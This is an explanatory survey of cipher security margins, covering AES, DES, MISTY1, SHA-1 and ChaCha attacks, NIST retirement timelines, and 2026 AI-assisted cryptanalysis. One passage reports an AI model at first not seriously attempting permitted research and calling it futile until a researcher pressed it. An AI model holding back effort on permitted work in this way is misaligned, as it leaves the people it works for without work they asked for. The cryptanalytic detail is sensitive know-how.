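Two sets of attacks cover every round of AES. Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich published the first in 2009, with related-key attacks on the full AES-192 and AES-256.

The weakness is in the key schedule. An attacker can choose the difference between two keys so that adding their subkeys cancels differences that have built up between the two blocks being encrypted. Few S-boxes then receive different inputs for the two blocks, so the cipher scrambles the pair much less thoroughly than it should. The schedule for 256-bit keys spreads differences slowly, which gives the attacker more opportunities to arrange these cancellations.

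Related-key attacks reverse the usual ranking of key sizes. They break the full AES-256 in 2^99.5 and the full AES-192 in 2^176, while Mouha lists no related-key attack on the full AES-128. The attacks also improved unusually fast. An earlier attack on AES-256 from the same year needed 2^131, so the work required fell by more than 31 bits within months. In 2010 Biryukov and four colleagues broke ten rounds of AES-256 with related keys in 2^45, which is within practical reach. Breaking the same ten rounds with a single key takes 2^253.

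These results prompted the cryptographer Bruce Schneier to call for more rounds, but NIST did not change the standard. An attacker needs a system that encrypts under several keys with exactly the right relation between them, which well-designed systems don't do. According to Aumasson, the attack on the full cipher uses four keys, and the relation is unusual even for the field because it holds between subkeys instead of the keys themselves.

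In his review for NIST, Mouha still classes the result as a cryptographic weakness, because it doesn't apply to every cipher with the same key and block size. He recommends generating every key uniformly at random, or imposing extra restrictions where keys have to be related. This avoids the problem in ordinary encryption, but it is less helpful when another scheme built from AES lets an attacker influence the keys.

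### Bicliques: all of AES-128 in 2^126

In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger attacked all ten rounds of AES-128 with a single unknown key. Their attack had a time complexity of about 2^126.2, a factor of 3.6 below exhaustive search.

The biclique attack still tests every key but avoids repeating some of the computation. It sorts the 2^128 keys into 2^112 groups of 2^16 each. The keys in a group are related so that they share many intermediate values, which the attacker computes once, recomputing only what changes from key to key. The attacker also uses a structure called a biclique to handle several rounds for the whole group at once. Testing a group then takes about as much work as 2^14.2 encryptions instead of 2^16.

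The complexity of a biclique attack depends little on the number of rounds. Derbez and colleagues' 2012 table lists an eight-round biclique attack at 2^125.3, so the last two rounds together add less than one bit. In the attacks that define the margin, a single round can add 50 bits or more.

Later versions of the attack changed the figures only slightly. Mouha lists one that takes 2^125.87, and another that needs just two texts and takes 2^126.59, though both use 2^60 blocks of memory. He concludes that the gain can only be a small constant factor, because the attacker still has to try every key on a reduced number of rounds. He adds that even this gain depends on the unit of work. NIST defines security strength by the number of "operations" needed to break an algorithm. If an operation can be smaller than a full encryption, bicliques don't lower the strength of AES at all.

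Aumasson goes further and says that in practice these attacks would take more resources than exhaustive search. He also points out that other researchers have extended the technique to every cipher built from repeated rounds. Mouha, by contrast, counts bicliques as a weakness because part of their speedup doesn't apply to all ciphers. The two views are compatible if every such cipher loses something and some lose more than others. Either way, a factor of four is no reason to replace AES.

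One test covers twelve rounds, two more than AES-128 has, but it assumes the attacker already knows the key. Aumasson considers such known-key results relevant mainly when a hash function uses the cipher as a component.

### NIST's verdict in 2021

Mouha's review was the first in NIST's programme to re-examine its cryptographic standards. He found that "the number of rounds for AES was well chosen" and that two decades of public work had not shown AES to be significantly weaker than NIST expected when choosing it. All three key sizes looked secure for the foreseeable future. If attacks broke another round, two or three would remain, which he thought might still be enough.

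He supported this by citing NIST's 2000 account of the attacks, which he says still holds. It does hold for the number of rounds broken. But NIST also said the seven-round attack needed nearly every possible text, and the 2013 attack needs about two billion times fewer. That is still an impossible amount of data to collect, so his practical conclusion is still correct.

Mouha notes in the review that researchers were still finding new properties of AES after about twenty years, including a new way to describe its key schedule.

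### Results from 2025 and 2026

Besides the faster seven-round attack, recent work has extended what attackers can do without recovering the key, without choosing the texts, or with very few texts.

A distinguisher is a test that tells a cipher's output from that of a random permutation without finding the key. Until May 2026, the longest distinguishers that worked for any unknown key covered six rounds of AES. That month, two groups submitted papers five days apart, each announcing the first for seven rounds. The earlier paper, *Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), describes a test that looks for groups of four texts whose differences follow a certain pattern. The probability of such a group is 2^-250.4 in seven-round AES, eight times the 2^-253.4 for a random permutation. To detect this, an attacker needs 2^126.2 texts, or 29 per cent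 of all possible blocks, and the test succeeds about 78 per cent of the time.

The later paper, *Related-Differential Distinguishers on up to 7 Rounds of AES* (Yan, Tan and Qi, 2026), describes a seven-round test that also needs fewer than all possible texts. It also reduces the data needed for five-round tests to 2^27.2 chosen texts, or 2^23.3 if the attacker can choose texts adaptively. Both papers show that seven rounds leave a detectable pattern in the output whatever the key is, but neither changes the margin, because key-recovery attacks already reached seven rounds.

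In August 2026, Sun and colleagues attacked seven rounds of AES-128 using only random known texts, rather than texts the attacker chooses. For more than a decade, the best attack of this kind had reached only six. They reached seven rounds with an adapted meet-in-the-middle attack and, more efficiently, with an adapted impossible-differential attack.

The increase in data for the less demanding attack follows from counting pairs. The attack needs 2^72 pairs of texts with the right differences. A random pair has a suitable input difference with probability 2^-64 and a suitable output difference with probability 2^-96, so the attacker needs 2^(72+64+96) = 2^232 random pairs, which 2^116.5 texts provide. An attacker who chooses the texts can force the input difference and needs only about 2^105 texts. Eli Biham and Shamir had suggested this kind of conversion in the early 1990s, but it had gone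 unused. The margin of AES-128 against an attacker who only observes random texts therefore did shrink in 2026, from four rounds to three.

Some attacks, at the other extreme, need hardly any data. *Polytopic Sieving* (Kölbl, 2026) recovers the key of four-round AES from three chosen texts in 2^40 time, or from four texts in less than 2^34. A five-round version of the attack needs ten texts. A 2025 attack in Sun and colleagues' survey needs only one known text for five rounds. It still takes 2^120 time, but it cuts the memory from 2^96 blocks to 2^40. These results matter less for AES itself than for designs that reuse part of it. Yan and colleagues point out that shortened AES is a common building block in other cryptographic schemes, and those schemes may have no spare rounds to protect them.

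Defenders have also made progress. In *New Techniques for Analyzing Differentials with Application to AES*, Dinur (2025) studied how likely a given difference between two inputs is to produce a given difference between the outputs. For a random permutation, every non-zero output difference has a probability of about 2^-128. Dinur showed that after eight rounds of AES, every such probability is within 2% of that value.

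He also proved that 40 rounds are almost perfectly pairwise independent, meaning that the outputs for any two inputs look like two different blocks drawn at random. The previous proof of a similar bound needed 9,000 rounds. Both of Dinur's results assume that every round has an independent random subkey, but real AES derives all its subkeys from one key. They also cover only what an attacker can learn from pairs of texts. Shin and colleagues' test uses groups of four, and the meet-in-the-middle attacks use sets of 256.

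## Do other standardised ciphers follow the same course, and what happens when a margin runs out?

AES-128 has kept its three spare rounds for a quarter of a century, but the block ciphers DES and MISTY1 and the hash function SHA-1 each lost their last spare round soon after somebody invented a new kind of attack. The consequences depended on how much work the full attack still took and what data the attacker had to collect first.

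### DES lost nine rounds in about two years

The US government adopted DES in 1977. It has 16 rounds, a 64-bit block and a key of only 56 bits. *The Not So Happily-Ever After End of AES' Security Fairytale* (Dunkelman, 2010) reports that for 14 years the best attack reached seven rounds. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) also mentions an attack by Davies on eight rounds.

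On either count, DES had at least twice as many rounds as anyone could attack. That would have satisfied the commenters who wanted NIST to require a factor of two from the AES finalists. It would also have met Bruce Schneier's rule, which Aumasson quotes, that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as anyone can break.

In 1990 Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which follows pairs of texts with a chosen difference through the cipher. They had found a difference that reappears after every two rounds of DES with a probability of about 1 in 234. Their attack on 15 rounds needed this to happen six times in a row, so roughly one pair in 2^47 followed the whole pattern. Repeating the pattern once more to reach the sixteenth round would have lowered the probability to 2^-55.1. That was no use, because exhaustive search takes only 2^55 trials. (A symmetry in DES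 halves the number of keys to try.)

In 1992 they found a way to add the missing round at the front without lowering the probability. In that round, the chosen difference can change only the 12 output bits of three S-boxes, so it has at most 2^12 possible effects. The attacker encrypts a batch of 2^13 texts that form 2^24 useful pairs. Whatever the first round does, 2^12 of these pairs cancel its effect and enter the second round with the right difference. The attacker doesn't know which ones, but in a pair that follows the pattern, 20 particular bits of the two outputs agree. The attacker can therefore find the candidates by sorting the outputs by those bits, without checking all 2^24 pairs.

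The full attack needs 2^47 chosen texts. The attacker discards more than 99.9% of the results immediately and analyses the rest in the time of 2^37 encryptions. The data requirement grew slowly with the number of rounds:

| Rounds of DES | Chosen texts needed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2^14 |
| 10 | 2^24 |
| 12 | 2^31 |
| 14 | 2^39 |
| 16 | 2^47 |

From ten rounds on, every two extra rounds of DES add only seven or eight bits to the time of the best attack, whereas the seventh round of AES alone adds about 50. DES had nine spare rounds to AES-128's three, but each spare DES round gave much less protection once the right method of attack existed.

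IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis much earlier. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith describes safeguards against it that the team built into the cipher from the start, around 1974. He credits these safeguards with forcing the attack to use more than 10^15 bytes of chosen text. The public count of seven rounds therefore measured only what outsiders could do.

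Mitsuru Matsui followed in 1993 with linear cryptanalysis, which uses equations relating bits of the text, its encryption and the key that hold slightly more or less than half the time. An improved version needs 2^43 texts, which the attacker has to know but not choose. Matsui (1994) reports in *The First Experimental Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that he carried it out on twelve computers in 50 days, spending 40 days generating the texts and their encryptions and ten searching for the key.

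A third method soon reached all 16 rounds. Davies's attack had stopped at eight because extending it to 16 would have required more texts than exist. Biham and Biryukov reduced the number needed to 2^50 in *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*.

### The short key finished DES

Matsui's experiment was a practical break of DES in the sense that he ran the attack, but he supplied the texts himself. A real attacker would have to collect about 70 terabytes of known text, all encrypted under one key. Aumasson therefore says that cryptanalysis has not practically broken DES or GOST, another cipher from the 1970s.

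Exhaustive search needs only one or two texts with their encryptions. Dunkelman recounts that NIST at first refused to replace DES and maintained that a 56-bit key was long enough. RSA Laboratories responded by publishing texts with their encryptions and offering $10,000 to the first person to find each key. Volunteers found the first key in 75 days, using somewhere between 14,000 and 80,000 computers. The second took 39 days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found the third in 56 hours with a machine it had built for $210,000.

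*A Chosen-Plaintext Linear Attack on DES*, written about 25 years after DES was developed, attributes the cipher's end mainly to its short key and still rates exhaustive search as the most realistic attack. Extra rounds would not have prevented exhaustive search, only made each trial slightly slower.

The designers of AES could prepare for both new methods because both were already public when work on the cipher began. Dunkelman notes that no pattern of differences across four rounds of AES has a probability above 2^-150, whereas the pattern that broke DES crossed 13 rounds with a probability of 2^-47. This is a good reason to expect AES to resist those two methods, but it doesn't cover methods that nobody has thought of.

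### MISTY1: proofs against the wrong attacks

MISTY1 shows how much that gap can matter. Matsui designed it in 1997 with a 64-bit block, a 128-bit key and eight rounds. Its structure has proofs of security against differential and linear attacks. It became part of an international standard, and a European expert project adopted it. For almost twenty years nobody broke all eight rounds. The best attack on seven rounds of the standard version took 2^121 time, only 128 times faster than exhaustive search.

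*Integral Cryptanalysis on Full MISTY1* (Todo, 2016) gives the full account of the attack that ended this in 2015. An integral attack uses a large set of chosen texts whose encryptions, when combined with exclusive-or, give zero in certain bits whatever the key. The attacker guesses subkeys for the last rounds, undoes those rounds and rejects any guess that does not give zero in those bits.

Such sets are hard to find. Earlier the same year, Todo had introduced the "division property", a way of tracking how these sums behave as a set passes through each part of a cipher. Applying it to MISTY1 showed that one of the two S-boxes disrupts the sums less than a slightly modified S-box would. Todo used this weakness to find a set that works across six rounds, and covered the other two by guessing subkeys.

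Todo's attack takes 2^121 time with about three-quarters of all possible texts, or 2^108.3 with 99.6%. By the end of July 2015, Bar-On (2015), in *A 2^{70} Attack on the Full MISTY1*, had cut the time to 2^69.5, using every possible text, by modifying the division property and refining the key recovery. Within a year, the cipher had gone from having one spare round to a full attack about 2^58 times faster than exhaustive search.

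Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle, since the Bitcoin network performs about 2^70 hash operations every second. But the victim would have to encrypt all 2^64 possible blocks under one key, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion encryptions a second. An attacker with a complete list of these blocks and their encryptions could also decrypt any message under that key by looking up each block, without recovering the key.

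Todo concluded that the attack would not affect practical use, and the standard seems to reflect that view. ISO/IEC (2010) includes MISTY1, and the catalogue has listed the standard as confirmed since September 2025. So a cipher can still be an international standard ten years after losing its whole margin.

### PRESENT has two rounds left

PRESENT, a standardised cipher for small devices, is in a similar position to MISTY1 in 2014. The version with an 80-bit key has 31 rounds, and Fluri and colleagues list a 2024 attack on 29 of them. The attack takes 2^78.87 time, less than half the work of exhaustive search, and needs 2^63.93 texts, or 95% of all possible texts.

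This attack has so little time and data to spare that it can barely be extended, so the two remaining rounds are safer than they look against small improvements to the same method. This limit gives little protection against a new method, as MISTY1 showed.

### SHA-1: from a paper attack to an $11,000 collision

SHA-1 is a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short string and uses no key. NIST standardised it in 1995. Its output has 160 bits, and its 80 steps correspond to a cipher's rounds.

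Digital signatures normally cover a message's hash, not the message itself. Anyone who can produce two messages with the same hash, called a collision, can therefore obtain a signature on one and attach it to the other. For a 160-bit hash, finding a collision by trial takes about 2^80 hash computations, far fewer than 2^160, because any two of the messages tried may match.

Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) described an attack on all 80 steps of SHA-1 that takes fewer than 2^69 computations. That left no spare steps, but nobody produced a collision for another twelve years. *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, recounts how researchers meanwhile tested their methods on shortened versions. They found collisions for 64 steps with 2^35 computations, then for 70 steps with 2^44, 73 steps with 2^50.7 and 75 steps with 2^57.7. Since an attack on the full function was already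 known, these results showed how close it was to being practical.

The price of a SHA-1 collision fell faster than planners expected. In 2012 Schneier forecast the cost of renting enough computing power to find one, using an attack that takes 2^61 computations and assuming that hardware would keep getting cheaper. His forecast was $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021, and he thought criminals could afford the 2018 price. Browser makers planned to reject SHA-1 certificates from 2017, a year earlier.

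In autumn 2015 Stevens and colleagues found a collision in SHA-1's main internal component, using 64 graphics cards for ten days. They estimated from this that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, between a sixth and a ninth of Schneier's figure for that year. Schneier had based his estimate on the same underlying attack, and the saving came from running it on graphics cards, which suited it much better than ordinary processors.

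| Year | Result | Work in SHA-1 computations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | collision attack on paper | under 2^69 | not given |
| 2012 | Schneier's forecast for 2015 | 2^61 | $700,000 |
| 2015 | estimate by Stevens and colleagues | same attack, on graphics cards | $75,000–120,000 |
| 2017 | first collision carried out | 2^64.7 on graphics cards | not given |
| 2020 | cheaper collision, estimated | 2^61.2 on graphics cards | $11,000 |
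| 2020 | chosen-prefix collision, carried out | 2^63.4 on graphics cards | $45,000, though the researchers paid $75,000 |

The figures for 2017 and 2020 come from Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, which measures work on graphics cards in a different unit. The attack of 2^61 computations becomes 2^64.7 in that unit, so the 2017 result is not a step backwards.

An ordinary collision gives the attacker little control over what the two messages contain. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with two different openings and computes endings that make the hashes match, which is far more useful for forgery. The best earlier methods took 2^77.1 hash computations, then 2^67.1. Leurent and Peyrin cut this to 2^63.4 and ran the attack on 900 rented graphics cards for two months. They then made two encryption keys in different names whose identity certificates had the same hash,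 so a signature certifying one person's key was also valid for the other's.

### Where the margins stand in 2026

The table shows the longest attacked version of several algorithms in use today. The AES rows give the single-key results discussed earlier. Most of the other cipher figures come from Fluri and colleagues' list of July 2026, and the SHA-3 row comes from Aumasson's older survey. The last column gives the work needed for exhaustive search or, for the hash functions, to find a collision by trial.

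| Algorithm | Rounds attacked | Rounds in all | Time | Texts | Generic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 2^105 | 2^128 |
| AES-192 | 9 | 12 | 2^182.5 | 2^117 | 2^192 |
| AES-256 | 10 | 14 | 2^253 | 2^111 | 2^256 |
| ChaCha | 7 | 20 | 2^148.2 | 2^127.7 | 2^256 |
| PRESENT-80 | 29 | 31 | 2^78.9 | 2^63.9 | 2^80 |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 | 32 | 2^61.8 | 2^31.2 | 2^64 |
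| Speck-32/64 | 14 | 22 | 2^60.6 | 2^30.3 | 2^64 |
| Skinny-64/64 | 17 | 32 | 2^61.8 | 2^59.5 | 2^64 |
| MISTY1 | 8 | 8 | 2^69.5 | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| SHA3-256 (collisions) | 5 | 24 | 20 days on graphics cards | – | 2^128 |
| SHA-1 (collisions) | 80 | 80 | 2^61.2 | – | 2^80 |

The share of spare rounds ranges from zero to almost four-fifths. Some of the ciphers with few spare rounds are also close to a limit on data. Simon-32/64 encrypts 32-bit blocks, so only 2^32 different texts exist, and the attack on it already uses more than half of them. ChaCha has no such limit in practice. The time needed to attack seven rounds of it has dropped by almost 90 bits since Aumasson's survey, although the newer attack needs more data.

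### How long a replacement takes

NIST reviews its standards even when nobody has broken them. A month after Mouha's 2021 review of AES, NIST added a list of possible changes for a future update.

NIST usually retires an algorithm in stages. It first advises against new uses or limits them, then deprecates the algorithm, which means people may still use it but should be moving away from it. Later it forbids using the algorithm to protect new data, and finally it withdraws the specification.

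| Algorithm | Early warnings | Deprecation or proposal | End of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | attacks on all 16 rounds, 1992–1994; exhaustive searches, late 1990s | proposal to withdraw, 2004 | 19 May 2005 |
| Triple-DES | limits on data per key, 2012 and 2017 | deprecated, 2019 | forbidden for new data after 31 December 2023; withdrawn the next day |
| SHA-1 | attack in 2005; NIST notice in March 2006 | deprecated for new signatures, 2011 | all remaining uses to end by 31 December 2030 |

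NIST (2005) withdrew DES roughly seven years after the $210,000 machine showed that one organisation could search all its keys. Triple-DES, which applies DES three times with separate keys, was the interim replacement. It fixed the problem of DES's short key but kept the 64-bit block.

That block size matters because encrypted blocks start to repeat by chance after about 2^32 of them, and in common ways of using a cipher each repetition reveals something about the messages. NIST (2023) records that the limit for three-key Triple-DES fell from 2^32 blocks per key to 2^20 in 2017. The new limit is eight megabytes, which reduces the chance of any repetition to about one in 30 million. Triple-DES thus lost NIST's approval without anyone attacking more of its rounds, but it remains in the ISO/IEC standard alongside MISTY1.

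SHA-1 has taken the longest to retire. In March 2006, a year after the first full attack, NIST told federal agencies to stop using it for signatures as soon as practical and to use its successors after 2010. NIST repeated the instruction to stop in nearly the same words in 2012 and 2015 (NIST, 2022). In December 2022 it set an end date of 2030 for every other use, 25 years after the first full attack.

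Outside government, 28.2% of website certificate signatures still used SHA-1 in September 2015, according to a survey that Stevens and colleagues cite. A month later, the industry body for certificates was planning a vote on whether to let companies keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016. It called off the vote after the new cost estimate appeared. Even in 2020, Leurent and Peyrin still found a trusted company selling SHA-1 certificates, and an older branch of the encryption program GnuPG used SHA-1 by default to certify identities.

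They attribute the delay to three things: migration is expensive, an actual collision took more than a decade to appear, and plain collisions are hard to turn into attacks on real systems. Procurement rules eventually add some pressure to migrate. NIST says that after 2030 the US government will not buy cryptographic modules that still use SHA-1, which gives vendors eight years from the announcement to submit new ones.

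The delay can do harm. Aumasson lists a few cases where cryptanalysis of a modern algorithm compromised a real system. One is Flame, malware that exploited a collision in MD5, an older relative of SHA-1.

### Recorded messages stay exposed

Replacing a cipher protects only messages encrypted afterwards. Anyone who copied earlier traffic still has it under the old cipher, and its owner cannot re-encrypt that copy. Fluri and colleagues likewise warn that a break may also undo the security of past systems. A DES message recorded in 1980 became readable in the late 1990s to anyone with a suitable machine, even if its sender had stopped using DES by then. Recorded traffic is also one reason to move early to post-quantum standards, which aim to withstand quantum computers.

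Some attacks don't work on old recordings, though, because an attacker cannot obtain more texts under a key that its owner has destroyed. An attack that needs 2^47 chosen texts is useless unless somebody obtained those texts while the key was in use. Exhaustive search needs very little data, so it threatens almost any recording once the key is short enough. For recorded messages, the attack that needs the least data may therefore matter more than the one that breaks the most rounds.

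Owners of old data also need the old algorithms to read it. NIST still allows Triple-DES for decrypting old data, and it expects some people to need SHA-1 for a similar purpose after 2030.

Old signatures are less exposed than old secrets when an algorithm weakens. To exploit a collision, an attacker has to prepare two documents with the same hash before the victim signs one of them, so a genuine SHA-1 signature from 1999 remains safe even though collisions are easier to find today. NIST's notices therefore let agencies keep verifying old signatures after telling them to stop making new ones. The verifier still needs independent evidence of the date, since a forger could claim that a new signature is old.

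## Do attacks keep improving, and has AI changed the pace?

Because a standard can take decades to replace, its designers have to guess how much attacks will improve in the meantime. Bruce Schneier thinks attacks always get better, and he has asked for many more rounds in AES. Aumasson thinks attacks on modern ciphers level off, and he has proposed fewer rounds. The record since then partly supports both views. In 2026, AI models also began to find new attacks, which neither man had allowed for.

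### Sixteen rounds or nine?

Schneier argued for more rounds in AES in July 2009, when related-key attacks on AES-256 were improving from month to month. He wrote in *Another New AES Attack* that the best attack on nine rounds had just gone from 2^120 time with four related keys to 2^39 time with two. In 2000, he and six colleagues had needed 2^224 time for the same nine rounds. He concluded that AES had a much smaller safety margin than people had believed, and he asked NIST for 16 rounds in AES-128, 20 in AES-192 and 28 in AES-256. He thought even more might be wise, to avoid revising the standard repeatedly.

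He did not think AES was in danger, though. In the same post, he wrote that AES-128 had more than enough margin for the foreseeable future and recommended it over AES-256 for new applications. When NIST chose Rijndael in 2000, he had predicted that somebody would find an academic attack within five years but that nobody would ever read Rijndael traffic. The first attacks on a full version of AES came nine years later and needed related keys.

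Aumasson only partly accepts "Schneier's law", his name for the saying that attacks always get better. Computing gets cheaper, so an attack costs less each year, and programmers find faster ways to run it. But a known technique usually yields only small further gains, and the large gains come from new kinds of attack. He expects attacks on modern designs to level off once cryptanalysts have done serious differential analysis. He also points out that some attacks got worse because somebody found a mistake in them.

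He therefore proposed nine rounds for AES-128, eight instead of 20 for the stream cipher ChaCha, and ten instead of 24 for the hash function SHA-3. The AES versions would run 1.1 to 1.3 times faster and the other two about 2.5 times faster. He wanted enough rounds to be confident that the algorithm would never be even "wounded", his grade for a cipher with an attack of around 2^100.

The table applies both proposals to the attacks published by 2026 that reach the most rounds. It counts single-key attacks for the ciphers and collision attacks for SHA-3. Each cell gives the number of spare rounds, with the total in brackets.

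| Algorithm | Rounds attacked | As standardised | Schneier's proposal | Aumasson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 3 (10) | 9 (16) | 2 (9) |
| AES-192 | 9 | 3 (12) | 11 (20) | 1 (10) |
| AES-256 | 10 | 4 (14) | 18 (28) | 1 (11) |
| ChaCha | 7 | 13 (20) | – | 1 (8) |
| SHA3-256 | 5 | 19 (24) | – | 5 (10) |

Aumasson's proposed round counts leave three ciphers with a single spare round, which Mouha's review for NIST describes as risky. All three would already have had only one spare round when he wrote. Apart from bicliques, his history of AES attacks lists no single-key attack beyond seven rounds, although attacks on nine rounds of AES-192 and ten rounds of AES-256 were already public. His choice of eleven rounds for AES-256 looks even weaker if related-key attacks count. Schneier mentions one on eleven rounds that takes 2^70 time, and a cipher with such an attack would be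 classed as broken on Aumasson's own scale.

Aumasson could reply that well-designed systems don't use related keys, and that the number of rounds is the wrong thing to worry about. He puts the chance that a reader's computer has a remotely exploitable flaw close to 100%. An attacker can buy an exploit for that flaw for far less than the cost of a 2^90 computation, and the exploit exposes every key on the machine, regardless of key length.

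Schneier and Aumasson largely agree on whether anyone will decrypt AES traffic, but they disagree about what spare rounds are for. Schneier wants them to protect against improvements in attacks that nobody can foresee, whereas Aumasson thinks they slow encryption to protect the part of the system that is already strongest.

### ChaCha lost almost 90 bits

Attacks on AES-128 since 2020 mostly fit Aumasson's view. No attack has reached an eighth round, and the July 2026 improvement at seven rounds somewhat reduced the work required for an attack that is still infeasible. Attacks on ChaCha fit his view much less well.

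ChaCha, a cipher that protects many web connections, expands a 256-bit key into a long stream of random-looking bits, which the user combines with the message. The first estimate in Aumasson's survey for an attack on seven rounds of ChaCha is about 2^248 operations, from a 2008 paper he co-wrote. By 2019, other researchers had refined the same technique and reduced the estimate to about 2^235. Aumasson used this reduction of 13 bits in 11 years as an example of slow progress.

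Fluri and colleagues list a time of 2^148.2 for the best attack on the same seven rounds, from a 2025 paper by Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo. The time fell by about 87 bits in six years, a drop that would have taken more than 70 years at the earlier pace.

The two attacks aren't quite comparable, because the newer one needs far more data. A 2016 version of the older attack, with a time of 2^237.7, uses the output of 2^96 instances of ChaCha. The 2025 attack needs 2^127.7, which is roughly 3.5 billion times as much if both figures use the same unit. The list doesn't specify whether they do. Aumasson also notes that the unit of time for the 2016 attack is unclear.

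Still, more data probably explains only a small part of the drop. Aumasson gives two versions of one six-round attack, the first taking 2^127.5 time and 2^37.5 data and the second taking 2^116 of each. The second version uses 2^78.5 times as much data but reduces the time by a factor of only 2^11.5. On seven rounds, using 2^32 times as much data came with a reduction in time by a factor of almost 2^90. Time also exceeds data in both seven-round attacks, so the larger of the two figures fell by the full amount.

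None of this makes ChaCha unsafe. The standard version has 13 more rounds than the one attacked, and 2^148 operations is far out of reach. Aumasson wrote that comparing attacks that need more than roughly 2^150 operations is meaningless for judging risk, because all of them are impossible. By that standard, almost the entire fall makes no difference to the risk. His eight-round version would probably still meet his target, since an eighth round should add to the 2^148, but with a much smaller margin than he thought. Fluri and colleagues mention a more demanding attack on seven and a half rounds, which would reduce that margin to half a round.

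### How much does a failed attack prove?

Aumasson sees reduced-round attacks as disguised failures, and he takes the same view of attacks that rely on unrealistic assumptions. If the best cryptanalysts could find only a related-key distinguisher, he argues, a practical key recovery is even less likely. He adds that researchers have a motive to present failures as attacks, because journals rarely accept negative results, while "one more round than last time" is publishable.

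This is a fair description of most of the literature. A long series of such papers is evidence that capable people tried and got stuck. Its strength depends on how hard they tried and whether they had the right methods. The attacks on seven rounds of ChaCha from 2008 to 2019 were also reports of failure, and they did not indicate that a much faster seven-round attack was possible. Seven-round attacks on DES and MISTY1 were reports of failure too, but differential cryptanalysis later led to an attack on full DES, and the division property led to one on full MISTY1.

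The argument is therefore strongest for AES, which has been studied the most, and weaker for a cipher that only a few teams have studied. AI models provide a new way to test the argument, because they make it much easier to look for attacks again.

### A week of searching by an AI model

The Möbius bridge, the idea behind the July 2026 attack on seven-round AES-128, came from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. An Anthropic researcher built a scaffold, software that let the model propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, and asked the model to improve on the best attacks on AES.

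At first the model did not seriously try to find an attack. Its early runs ended with messages saying there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas and found some that would help against six rounds of the cipher.

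The researcher next suggested seven rounds. Anthropic counts three substantive prompts after that. One told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, another told it not to switch to a different cipher, and the last repeated that the goal was a hard, genuine discovery. Three days later the model came up with the Möbius bridge. After a few more days and a total of one billion tokens (word fragments) of output, it had refined the idea into the published attack. The search took about a week and cost roughly $100,000.

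The prompts that Anthropic published contain no cryptographic ideas. During the search, humans only chose the target and insisted that the model keep going, though their insistence seems to have mattered a great deal.

The discovery may not have needed an AI model. Bao and colleagues published an attack based on the same property of the S-box one day later, so specialists could find the idea in 2026. The Anthropic researchers, who say they are not experts in cryptography, found it with an AI model, so AI did change who could find it.

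### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the attack was correct. They put in several hundred hours, partly to learn enough cryptography to follow it. Nobody can test an attack that takes 2^89 operations by running it, so Nasr and Carlini checked its parts:

- They proved that the right key always produces a matching fingerprint, apart from rare cases that the attack allows for.
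- They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that wrong keys rarely match, and confirmed this by trying every case in small examples.
- They ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with seven rounds, which has a two-by-two array of 6-bit values instead of a four-by-four array of bytes.
- They timed the two operations that the attack repeats most, for both the new attack and the 2013 one, to make sure that the savings were real on an actual computer.

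The miniature cipher has only 2^24 keys, while the attack's table alone takes 2^36 space. Trying every key would be much faster, so the experiment shows only that the attack's parts work together. The resources needed for the full attack have only been calculated, as is true of every attack on seven-round AES-128.

Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography, as it already has for software bugs that AI models find. This would mainly slow down attacks that need too much computation to run, because anyone can test a practical attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it.

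### Larger gains on less-studied designs

Anthropic announced two such attacks at the same time. One is on 13 of the 24 rounds of the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA), an internationally standardised block cipher for small devices. The earlier attack on 13 rounds was theoretical, but the model's attack finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The other attack recovers keys from Serpent, an AES finalist, when the cipher is reduced to six of its 32 rounds.

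| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier best at that number of rounds | Mythos Preview | Rounds beyond the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^99 time, 2^105 texts | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 time, 2^105 texts | 3 |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^86 time, 2^98 pairs of texts | under an hour, under 2^30 texts | 11 |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | 2^90 decryptions, over 2^70 pairs of texts | practical, figures not given | 26 |

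The data needed to attack 13 rounds of LEA fell by a factor of at least 2^68, which made a previously academic attack on the shortened cipher practical. Anthropic called this work preliminary because it had not yet determined how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, or how well the attack extends to 14 rounds. The last column overstates the margin where other attacks reach more rounds. For Serpent with longer keys, other attacks had already reached eight or nine rounds by 2000.

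All three results reduced the resources an attack needs, but as far as Anthropic reports, none broke more rounds than earlier attacks had. That may change for LEA, because the attack on it runs in an hour, which leaves a lot of room to add another round. The AES attack leaves very little.

The gains also look larger for designs that had received less scrutiny, although this is a small sample of results that Anthropic chose to announce. Anthropic found improvements of less than a factor of ten on three other designs, including SHA-1. It expects AI models to find serious weaknesses mainly in the many ciphers that have received less study than they deserve.

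HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, fared worst. It was a candidate in a NIST process for signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that halves its effective key length. This took 60 hours and about $100,000. The expected work of breaking the smallest version fell from 2^64 to 2^38. Doubling the key size would restore the security but remove most of the scheme's appeal, and its developer withdrew it. HAWK's security rests on a single mathematical problem, so it has no spare rounds to act as a security margin.

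### CryptanalysisBench

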